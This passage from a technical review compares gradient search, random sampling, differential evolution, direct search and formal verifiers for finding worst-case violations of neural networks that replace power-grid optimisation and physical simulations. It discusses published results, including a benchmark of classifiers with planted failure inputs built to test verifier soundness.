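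Parker counts a run as converged if it ends within 500 iterations at a point that satisfies the constraints. Such a point gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case violation, but it need not be a local maximum. The AC equations can also have several solutions for the same inputs, and the solver may return one that a real grid would not settle into. Solving the equations again at each bad input, starting from normal voltages, would be a sensible check that the error is still there.

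### How much demand a line-switching network can leave unserved

A live power line can start a wildfire, so operators may switch lines off when the risk is high. Choosing the lines is an optimisation problem that weighs the share of demand served against the share of fire risk on the lines left on. An exact solver needs more than 15 hours for a 118-bus grid. In their 2025 study of line switching, Chevalier and colleagues trained neural networks to choose the lines from the demands, the fire risk of each line and the weight given to risk. An operator then adjusts the generators to serve as much demand as the remaining lines allow. The worst case is

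$$\max_{\text{inputs}} \; \min_{\text{generator settings}} \; \text{unserved demand}$$

As in Tekeler's work on the smallest correction, duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, so that a single search can handle both levels. This requires a convex inner problem. Chevalier and colleagues therefore replaced the AC equations with a relaxation that allows every real state of the grid and some impossible ones. The extra freedom can only reduce the unserved demand. For any input,

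$$\text{dual value} \;\le\; \text{relaxed unserved demand} \;\le\; \text{true unserved demand} \;\le\; \text{worst case}$$

Any point that satisfies the constraints of the combined problem gives a lower bound on the worst-case violation, even if the search stops far from the maximum. IPOPT took between 1 and 31 seconds per search on networks with up to 9.6 million parameters.

The network outputs a probability for each line, and the one remaining approximation is that the search treats a line with a probability of 0.7 as partly switched on. In practice the line is either on or off, so after the search the study rounds each probability and recomputes the unserved demand with the full AC equations. The table compares the results with the worst of 100 random inputs. Each range covers four networks of different sizes, and the units appear to be hundreds of megawatts.

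| Grid | Search | Worst of 100 samples | Search relative to samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.35–2.97 | 1.72–2.05 | 1.1–1.6 times |
| 24 buses | 18.97–20.79 | 5.78–7.30 | 2.6–3.6 times |
| 118 buses | 28.18–39.13 | 23.07–28.88 | 1.2–1.4 times |

The search found more unserved demand than the samples in all 12 cases. Its advantage looked much larger before rounding. For the smallest network on the 24-bus grid, the search found 18.05 and the samples 1.49, a factor of 12. Rounding raised these figures to 20.79 and 5.78, which reduced the factor to 3.6. The rounded figures are the relevant ones because an operator would use the rounded decisions.

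One search and 100 samples need roughly similar amounts of computing, because recomputing the unserved demand for one input typically took about a hundredth of the time of a search. The study is therefore one of the closest to an equal-budget test of local search against sampling on a power grid, although it used an interior-point method instead of projected gradient steps.

The result also depends on the sampler. On the 14-bus grid, the search raised most active loads to their upper limit and lowered most reactive loads to their lower limit. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that higher active loads mean there is more demand to lose, while lower reactive loads lead the network to switch off more lines. When there are many loads, independent random samples almost never produce this pattern. A sampler with one common factor for active loads and another for reactive loads would come much closer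 to it.

The neural network's errors cause only part of the unserved demand. If the operator gives fire risk a high weight, even the best choice of lines may leave many customers without power. Solving the exact switching problem at the worst input would show how much of the unserved demand comes from the network's errors. This would take a long time on the 118-bus grid but should be feasible on the smaller ones.

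### Violations that a simple gradient search missed

Direct evidence shows that gradient search can miss AC violations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how 13 verification tools performed on shared problems. One set contains 69 problems about AC-OPF models. In each, the tool must determine whether any demand pattern within a given range can push a violation above a given threshold. The range surrounds a demand pattern that has a feasible solution. The part of the network that predicts the solution uses only ReLUs, and extra layers compute the violation with quadratic and trigonometric functions.

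α,β-CROWN answered 68 of the 69 questions. It proved that no violation was possible in 62 cases and found an actual violation in the other six. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a projected gradient search and then tries to prove the property with simple bounds. It proved 17 cases and found none of the six violations.

The benchmark's designers had adjusted the ranges and thresholds until a simple projected gradient search found no violations, which removed the cases in which that search works. The result therefore shows that violations can remain after such a search finds nothing, but not how often this happens. SobolBox, which spreads sample points evenly over the range and refines the most promising ones without using the network's weights, found three violations that the gradient search had missed.

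The result also shows that verifiers can now finish many AC problems if the question is narrow enough. The time limit averaged ten minutes per question. But a yes-or-no answer at one threshold does not give the size of the worst violation, which takes a series of such questions to find.

### Certified bounds on grids of 57 to 793 buses

Giraud and colleagues used α,β-CROWN in this way on two kinds of AC-OPF model. The first, a power network, predicts each generator's active power and voltage, and a separate solver then computes the rest of the grid's state. The verifier can't analyse that solver's iterations, so it can check only the generator limits that apply directly to the network's outputs. The second, a voltage network, predicts both voltage components at every bus. Explicit formulas then give the currents and powers, so the verifier can also check reactive power, line currents and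 all the voltages.

The table gives the largest violation of a generator's active power limits, in per unit, for networks with ordinary training.

| Grid | Power network, 5,000 test samples | Power network, upper bound | Voltage network, 5,000 test samples | Voltage network, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 2.37 | 0.10 | 68.89 |
| 118 buses | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.21 | 70.98 |
| 300 buses | 0.00 | 29.73 | 3.80 | 171.85 |
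| 793 buses | 0.00 | 38.86 | 0.75 | 3,820 |

It would be a mistake to read the last row as a violation of 3,820 per unit that the samples missed. That is 382,000 MW, about 29 times the nominal load of the whole grid. If $S$ is the largest sampled violation, $V$ the true worst case and $U$ the upper bound, the gap has two parts:

$$U - S = (V - S) + (U - V)$$

The first part is what the samples missed, which may well be large because the correlated test loads stay away from most corners of the box. The second is the looseness of the upper bound. The table doesn't show how large each part is.

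A further experiment suggests that the bounds are often very loose. Giraud and colleagues took networks trained with an extra penalty, whose bounds are much tighter to begin with, and narrowed the box step by step from 60–100% of each load towards a single point at 80%. Nearly all the bounds for the power networks fell close to zero, but large bounds remained for the voltage networks even in very small boxes, where the true violation can hardly differ from its value at the centre. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to the relaxation of the nonlinear equations and the limited computing time.

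A gradient search on the same networks would help to separate the two parts. Any violation it found above the sampled maximum would raise the lower bound and show how much the samples had missed. If many searches from varied starting points found nothing larger, a loose upper bound would become the more likely explanation, though not a proven one.

### Bisection and timeouts

Giraud and colleagues use bisection to turn yes-or-no answers into a bound. They keep a lower and an upper end for the threshold and ask whether the violation can exceed the value halfway between them. If the verifier proves that it can't, the upper end moves down to that value. If the verifier finds an input whose violation exceeds that value, the lower end moves up to that violation.

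Suppose the search starts with a proven upper bound of 16 per unit:

| Threshold tested | Verifier's answer | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | Proved safe | 0 | 8.0 |
| 4.0 | Input found with a violation of 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| 6.6 | Timeout | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 7.3 | Proved safe | 6.6 | 7.3 |

After the timeout, the search raises the lower end to 6.6 so that it can continue, although it has found no input with a violation that large. Only the upper end of the final interval from 6.6 to 7.3 is proven, so the worst case could be anywhere from 5.2 to 7.3.

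A timeout also stops the search from trying lower thresholds. If the first question times out, the search never tests anything below 8, even if it could have found a proof at 3. Giraud and colleagues allowed 100 seconds in total on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones, so this may have affected many of their bounds.

Their procedure returns only the upper end. It could easily also store the largest violation that the verifier found at an actual input, 5.2 in this example. A gradient search before the bisection could raise this figure and avoid testing thresholds that a known violation already exceeds.

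### Training on the upper bound

Giraud and colleagues mainly aimed to reduce the upper bounds during training by penalising the bounds that CROWN calculates for the whole box. CROWN builds these bounds from differentiable operations, so training can adjust the weights to lower them.

CROWN's quick calculation needs linear bounds for the AC equations. For products, Giraud and colleagues use the enclosing planes described earlier. For the magnitude of a voltage or current with components $a$ and $b$, they use

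$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \;\le\; \max(|a|, |b|) + (\sqrt 2 - 1)\min(|a|, |b|)$$

With components of 0.8 and 0.6, the true magnitude is 1 and the bound is 1.05. The bound is never more than about 8% too high.

Training starts with 50 passes through the data without penalties, so that the network first learns to predict reasonable solutions. It then adds penalties on voltages and currents, and after 300 passes also on generator power. Generator power comes last because the voltages and currents have narrower ranges by then, so the planes around their products fit more closely. Halfway through, training also sets half of the weights to zero, which makes the final network easier to verify.

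The next table gives the same measures as before for networks trained with the penalties.

| Grid | Power network, 5,000 test samples | Power network, upper bound | Voltage network, 5,000 test samples | Voltage network, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 1.31 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 0.00 | 1.14 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 0.00 | 16.50 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.00 | 4.11 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

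The upper bounds for the voltage networks fell by between 90% and 99.9%. On the 118-bus grid, the worst case is now known to lie between 1.48 and 2.32 per unit, a narrow range for an AC model. For line currents on the 57-bus grid, the bound fell from 10.96 to zero, so the network's predicted state never overloads a line for any input in the box.

It is less clear whether the true worst cases fell. The largest sampled violation of the voltage networks rose slightly on three of the four grids, and on the 57-bus grid it rose from 0.10 to 0.30. A new upper bound below the old network's largest sampled violation would prove an improvement, but no constraint has one. Some of the decrease in the upper bounds must come from networks that are easier to bound, and the rest may come from smaller violations. An operator benefits either way, because accepting a model requires a low upper bound. But the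 reduction in the upper bound shouldn't be reported as a reduction in the worst-case violation.

The penalty is an average over all the generators, lines or buses in each group, so a few can keep large violations while most improve. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator bounds fell below 0.5% of capacity, but a few remained well above that. Giraud and colleagues argue that violations of generator limits matter less than others, because an operator can clip the settings to those limits. But clipping changes the power balance, so the voltages and line currents would differ from those the verifier checked.

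The extra computing time is moderate. Training the voltage network for the 793-bus grid took 28 hours instead of 20, and the power networks took about as long to train as before.

The loss of accuracy is a bigger concern. The voltages a network predicts imply a demand at each bus, which may not match the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the average match at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. The certified constraints do not include this mismatch, so the proofs apply to the predicted grid state, and the real state would be somewhat different.

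## Evidence from outside power systems

Several studies in other fields where neural networks replace slow calculations have also compared ways of searching for bad inputs. Their networks predict physical quantities, control a machine or classify images, so none is a learned optimisation model in the strict sense. But the searches also maximise some function of a network's output over a limited set of inputs, so they help to show whether the pattern from power grids is general.

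The largest reported advantage over random sampling comes from nuclear engineering. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, tested four networks that replace simulations of a heat exchanger. The networks predict the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. Their 102 inputs are the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. All four look accurate, with test errors between 1.3% and 1.5%.

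The search could alter only 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the inputs, and each new value had to lie within one standard deviation of the training average. An attempt succeeded if it changed the prediction by more than 30%.

### How differential evolution works

Roy and colleagues used differential evolution, a directed search that needs no gradient. It keeps a population of candidate inputs and builds each new candidate from the best one and two others:

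$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{best}} + F\,(x_a - x_b)$$

$F$ is a random number between 0.5 and 1. The method compares each new candidate with one existing candidate and keeps the one with the larger objective. As the population gathers around a good input, the differences between candidates shrink, so the steps become shorter without a step-size rule.

The one-demand example from earlier has a local maximum violation of 30 MW at a demand of 30 MW, and a global maximum of 190 MW at 100 MW. Suppose the candidates are demands of 20, 30, 45 and 55 MW, with violations of 20, 30, 25 and 55 MW. With $F = 0.8$, adding the scaled difference between 45 and 20 MW to the best candidate gives 55 + 0.8 × 25 = 75 MW, where the violation is 115 MW. If this new candidate is compared with the one at 30 MW, it replaces it. A gradient search with short steps would have stayed at the local maximum.

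In the heat-exchanger study, each candidate specifies which inputs to change and their new values, so the method also searches for the inputs that matter most.

### Success rates of 94.5% and 1.0%, with unequal budgets

As a baseline, Roy and colleagues made 50 random changes to each of 310 test cases, under the same limits. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method succeeded.

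| Network | Random, 3 inputs | Differential evolution, 3 inputs | Random, 10 inputs | Differential evolution, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0.3 | 13.1 | 0.6 | 36.1 |
| NOMAD | 0.0 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 62.3 |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.9 | 25.2 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| S-DeepONet | 1.0 | 94.5 | 8.7 | 100 |

With three altered inputs, differential evolution used a population of 120 for up to 150 generations, or up to 18,000 evaluations of the network, which is 360 times as many as the baseline. A short local search then refined the result.

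For S-DeepONet, a success rate of 1.0% means that random changes succeeded in 3 of the 310 cases. If each random change had the same chance of succeeding in every case, that chance would be about 0.02%, and trying 18,000 per case would succeed in about 97% of cases. If those three cases were unusually easy and random changes could never succeed in the others, the rate would stay at 1%. The published figures are compatible with anything in between, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from directing the search and how much from the larger budget.

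There is some reason to think that guiding the search matters. S-DeepONet responds mainly to four of its 102 inputs: the speed of the incoming fluid and the last three heat-flux values. Of the 171,700 ways to choose three inputs, only four consist entirely of these sensitive inputs, so 18,000 random choices would include one of those four only about a third of the time. Differential evolution, in contrast, keeps a good choice once it has found one. However, altering two of the sensitive inputs may often be enough, and random choices include two of them much more often.

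### Gradient search on the same networks

The comparison with random changes doesn't test gradient search, because differential evolution doesn't use gradients. Roy and colleagues also ran projected gradient search, with 100 steps of size 0.01 and random restarts. The table gives success rates in percent, with gradient search first and differential evolution second. All the figures are even, which suggests they come from a subset of 50 cases.

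| Network | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0 / 12 | 10 / 16 | 10 / 30 | 36 / 36 |
| NOMAD | 16 / 12 | 30 / 22 | 44 / 50 | 82 / 66 |
| POD-DeepONet | 6 / 34 | 0 / 34 | 6 / 34 | 6 / 34 |
| S-DeepONet | 8 / 26 | 6 / 94 | 22 / 100 | 44 / 100 |

Differential evolution did better in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and gradient search did better in three. Roy and colleagues attribute gradient search's weaker results to poor gradients in some network designs. For example, they describe the gradients of POD-DeepONet, which combines a small number of fixed patterns, as nearly flat.

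The running times differ here too. A gradient search took 4 to 5 seconds on three of the networks and 52 seconds on S-DeepONet, while differential evolution took between 30 seconds and 5 minutes. On NOMAD with ten altered inputs, gradient search succeeded more often in about a sixtieth of the time. On MIMONet, a tester could have run many more gradient searches in the time differential evolution took.

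The settings may also have limited the gradient search. Each input has an allowed range of two standard deviations. If each step moved an input by at most 0.01, as steps based on the gradient's sign would, 100 steps would cover only half of that range. On POD-DeepONet, the success rate was 6% when the search could alter one input and 0% when it could alter three. The three-input search could have altered only one input, so it missed successful changes that the one-input search had found.

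The inputs with the largest gradients in S-DeepONet were almost exactly the ones that differential evolution chose most often, with a correlation of 0.99. A tester could therefore use the gradient to choose a few inputs and differential evolution to set their values, which would make the differential evolution search much smaller.

### A large change is not always a large error

The 30% threshold applies to the change from the network's original prediction, not to the difference from the correct answer. When only one input could change, every successful attempt on three of the four networks altered the speed or temperature of the incoming fluid. A real heat exchanger would also respond to such an alteration, so part of the change in prediction may be correct. A constraint violation doesn't have this problem, because its formula compares the prediction with a known limit.

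For S-DeepONet with three altered inputs, most of the change is probably error, because the search concentrated on the last few heat-flux values, which cover only a small part of the wall. But the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Every training profile is half a sine wave with a peak between 8,000 and 20,000 watts per square metre, so the flux at the last three points is always below 2,000. The search could only replace these fluxes with values of at least 6,285.

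Roy and colleagues argue that the altered inputs lie within the convex hull of the training data, meaning they are weighted averages of training inputs. This can't be right for the altered profiles, because a weighted average of half sine waves with the same width is another half sine wave. As with the unrealistic corners of the demand box, a faulty sensor could produce such a profile, but normal operation probably would not. Running the original simulation on some of the bad inputs would show how wrong the predictions are, and each run would take 45 to 90 minutes.

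### What missed maxima changed in a choice of controllers

*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when testers of learned controllers replace exact verification with gradient search. The networks output control decisions and learned by trial and error to earn a high reward, without correct answers from a solver. One type, Aurora, sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. The other two balance a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and drive a car out of a valley (Mountain Car).

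Amir and colleagues wanted to find controllers that would also work in conditions outside their training. They reasoned that good controllers make similar decisions, while each bad one fails in its own way. For each task they took 16 controllers and computed the largest disagreement between every two of them over the input domain:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal D} |N_1(x) - N_2(x)|$$

The method then repeatedly discarded the controllers that disagreed most with the rest. With exact verification, all the remaining controllers performed well in the new conditions. On Cartpole, for example, 11 of the 16 controllers were poor, and the method removed all 11.

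The researchers repeated the selection with three gradient methods in place of the verifier: a single gradient step, a projected gradient search, and the same search with extra constraints on the outputs. The 16 controllers make 120 pairs.

| Controllers | Gradient method | Same maximum as verifier | Smaller maximum | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, short training | Single step | 70 | 50 | 0 |
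| Aurora, short training | Projected search | 104 | 16 | 0 |
| Aurora, long training | Single step | 111 | 9 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | Constrained search | 38 | 35 | 47 |
| Cartpole | Constrained search | 56 | 61 | 3 |

On Aurora with short training, projected search matched the verifier for 87% of the pairs, but a poor controller still survived under one of the three rules that Amir and colleagues tried for discarding controllers. On Mountain Car and Cartpole, poor controllers survived under all three. A search that stops short can only make two controllers look more alike than they are, so the errors don't average out. An engineer who uses gradient search to choose among OPF models has the same problem, because the model that is hardest to search may look the safest.

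The constrained search did worst. It had to find a large disagreement while keeping both outputs on the required side of zero, and it subtracted a penalty from the objective whenever an output crossed to the wrong side.

These results are from 2023, and the searches were simple by current standards. The published pseudocode returns the last input instead of the best one, and the suggested starting point is the centre of the box. Better searches might have closed much of the gap on Aurora. The study also did not test random sampling, which could have worked well on Cartpole, whose network has only four inputs.

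### Combining gradient steps with direct search

If gradient search gets stuck where a gradient-free search does not, it makes sense to alternate between them. In *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, Bouchet and Vidal (2025) alternated between the two to find the best input to a trained network, which is mathematically the same task as finding the worst.

The direct search tries points at a distance $r$ from the current input, in both directions along a set of perpendicular axes. If one of them is better, the search moves there and doubles $r$. Otherwise it halves $r$. It also tests points away from those already visited, which in theory guarantees that it eventually approaches a local maximum. The combined method starts each iteration with a gradient attack and then runs the direct search from the better of the old and new inputs.

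The two-demand example shows why this can help. At (0.7, 0.7) the gradient is zero and the violation is 0.02. A direct search with $r = 0.3$ along the two demands would try (1.0, 0.7), where the violation is 0.03. From there, following the gradient leads to the true maximum in the corner.

Bouchet and Vidal compared the methods on three problems:

- The first network classifies images, and its outputs are class probabilities. The task was to mix 100 images so that the output matched a target. All the methods that relied only on gradients stalled near the starting point, while direct search came close to the optimum. The combined method began more slowly than direct search, because its attack steps also failed near the start, but it ended several orders of magnitude closer to the optimum.
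- The second network predicts the cost of crossing each part of a video-game map, and a path-finding problem then uses these costs. The outputs are therefore inputs to an optimisation problem, not optimal decisions. The gradient methods made quick progress and then stopped improving. The combined method gave the best final result.
- The third network makes physical predictions, the temperature and chemical concentrations in a biodiesel reactor. The task was to choose the heating time and power for 40 tanks within an energy budget. All the gradient methods reached the same objective value.

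In the biodiesel problem, every tank started at 60 seconds and 2 watts, and two of the gradient methods returned 60.14 seconds and 4.99 watts for every tank. The tanks differ only in the price of energy, which affects only the budget. The penalty for exceeding the budget has no gradient until the budget is used up, so until then the gradient is the same for every tank. The returned settings use about 300 joules per tank, which is almost exactly the budget. Both methods had raised the power in all the tanks together until they reached the budget limit, although energy costs seven times as much in the most expensive tank as in the cheapest. Direct search and the combined method found solutions with different settings for different tanks.

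On the biodiesel problem, the attack step helped early on, but later it helped only when the allowed change was small. It was also slow, so the combined method completed about a tenth as many iterations as direct search in the same time, and direct search made faster progress. Bouchet and Vidal conclude that the attack step is not reliable alone but contributes a good deal to the combined method.

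None of the gradient methods restarted from other inputs, so the study doesn't show that direct search is better than multi-start gradient search. Random starts, for instance, would have broken the symmetry between the tanks. For an OPF model with 199 demands, one round of direct search takes 398 runs of the network, so a tester could easily add a few rounds wherever a gradient search stops.

### Bad inputs planted in advance

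In most tests on large networks, when a search finds nothing, nobody knows whether it missed something. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this uncertainty by using 26 classifiers trained to fail at chosen inputs, 206 in total. Each of these inputs is a slightly changed example that a classifier puts in the wrong class.

Zhou and colleagues trained the network to choose the wrong class at the planted input, but only by a small margin, and the correct class everywhere else that a gradient attack searched. In each pass through the data, an attack searched for other bad inputs near each example, and training corrected the network there. Corrections at one input tended to undo earlier ones, so they trained on the attack's results from several recent passes together. Finally, they ran a stronger attack and removed every case in which it found a bad input.

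This benchmark was built so that gradient attacks fail on it, so it doesn't show how often they fail on ordinary networks. Its planted inputs are also misclassified by only a small margin, and Zhou and colleagues found that a larger margin made them easier for attacks to find. In classification, an input misclassified by a small margin still counts as a complete failure, but the equivalent in a regression model would be a violation just above zero. The benchmark is therefore weaker evidence that a gradient search would miss a very large violation.

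Repeatedly retraining an OPF model on the inputs that a gradient search finds follows the second half of this method. The final check therefore needs an exact solver, or at least a different kind of search, as it does for OPF models trained on a solver's worst cases.

The benchmark is mainly for testing verifiers. Any verifier that declares one of the planted cases safe must contain an error, and Zhou and colleagues found real bugs this way in three well-known tools, including α,β-CROWN. Earlier, in the 2023 verification competition, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every case in one set, but the proofs turned out to be unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of SoundnessBench in which every case has a bad input.

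The upper bounds for OPF models therefore depend on the verifier's code as well as its mathematics. Gradient search can partly check these bounds. If it finds an input in the domain whose violation exceeds the claimed upper bound by more than rounding error, the bound is wrong.
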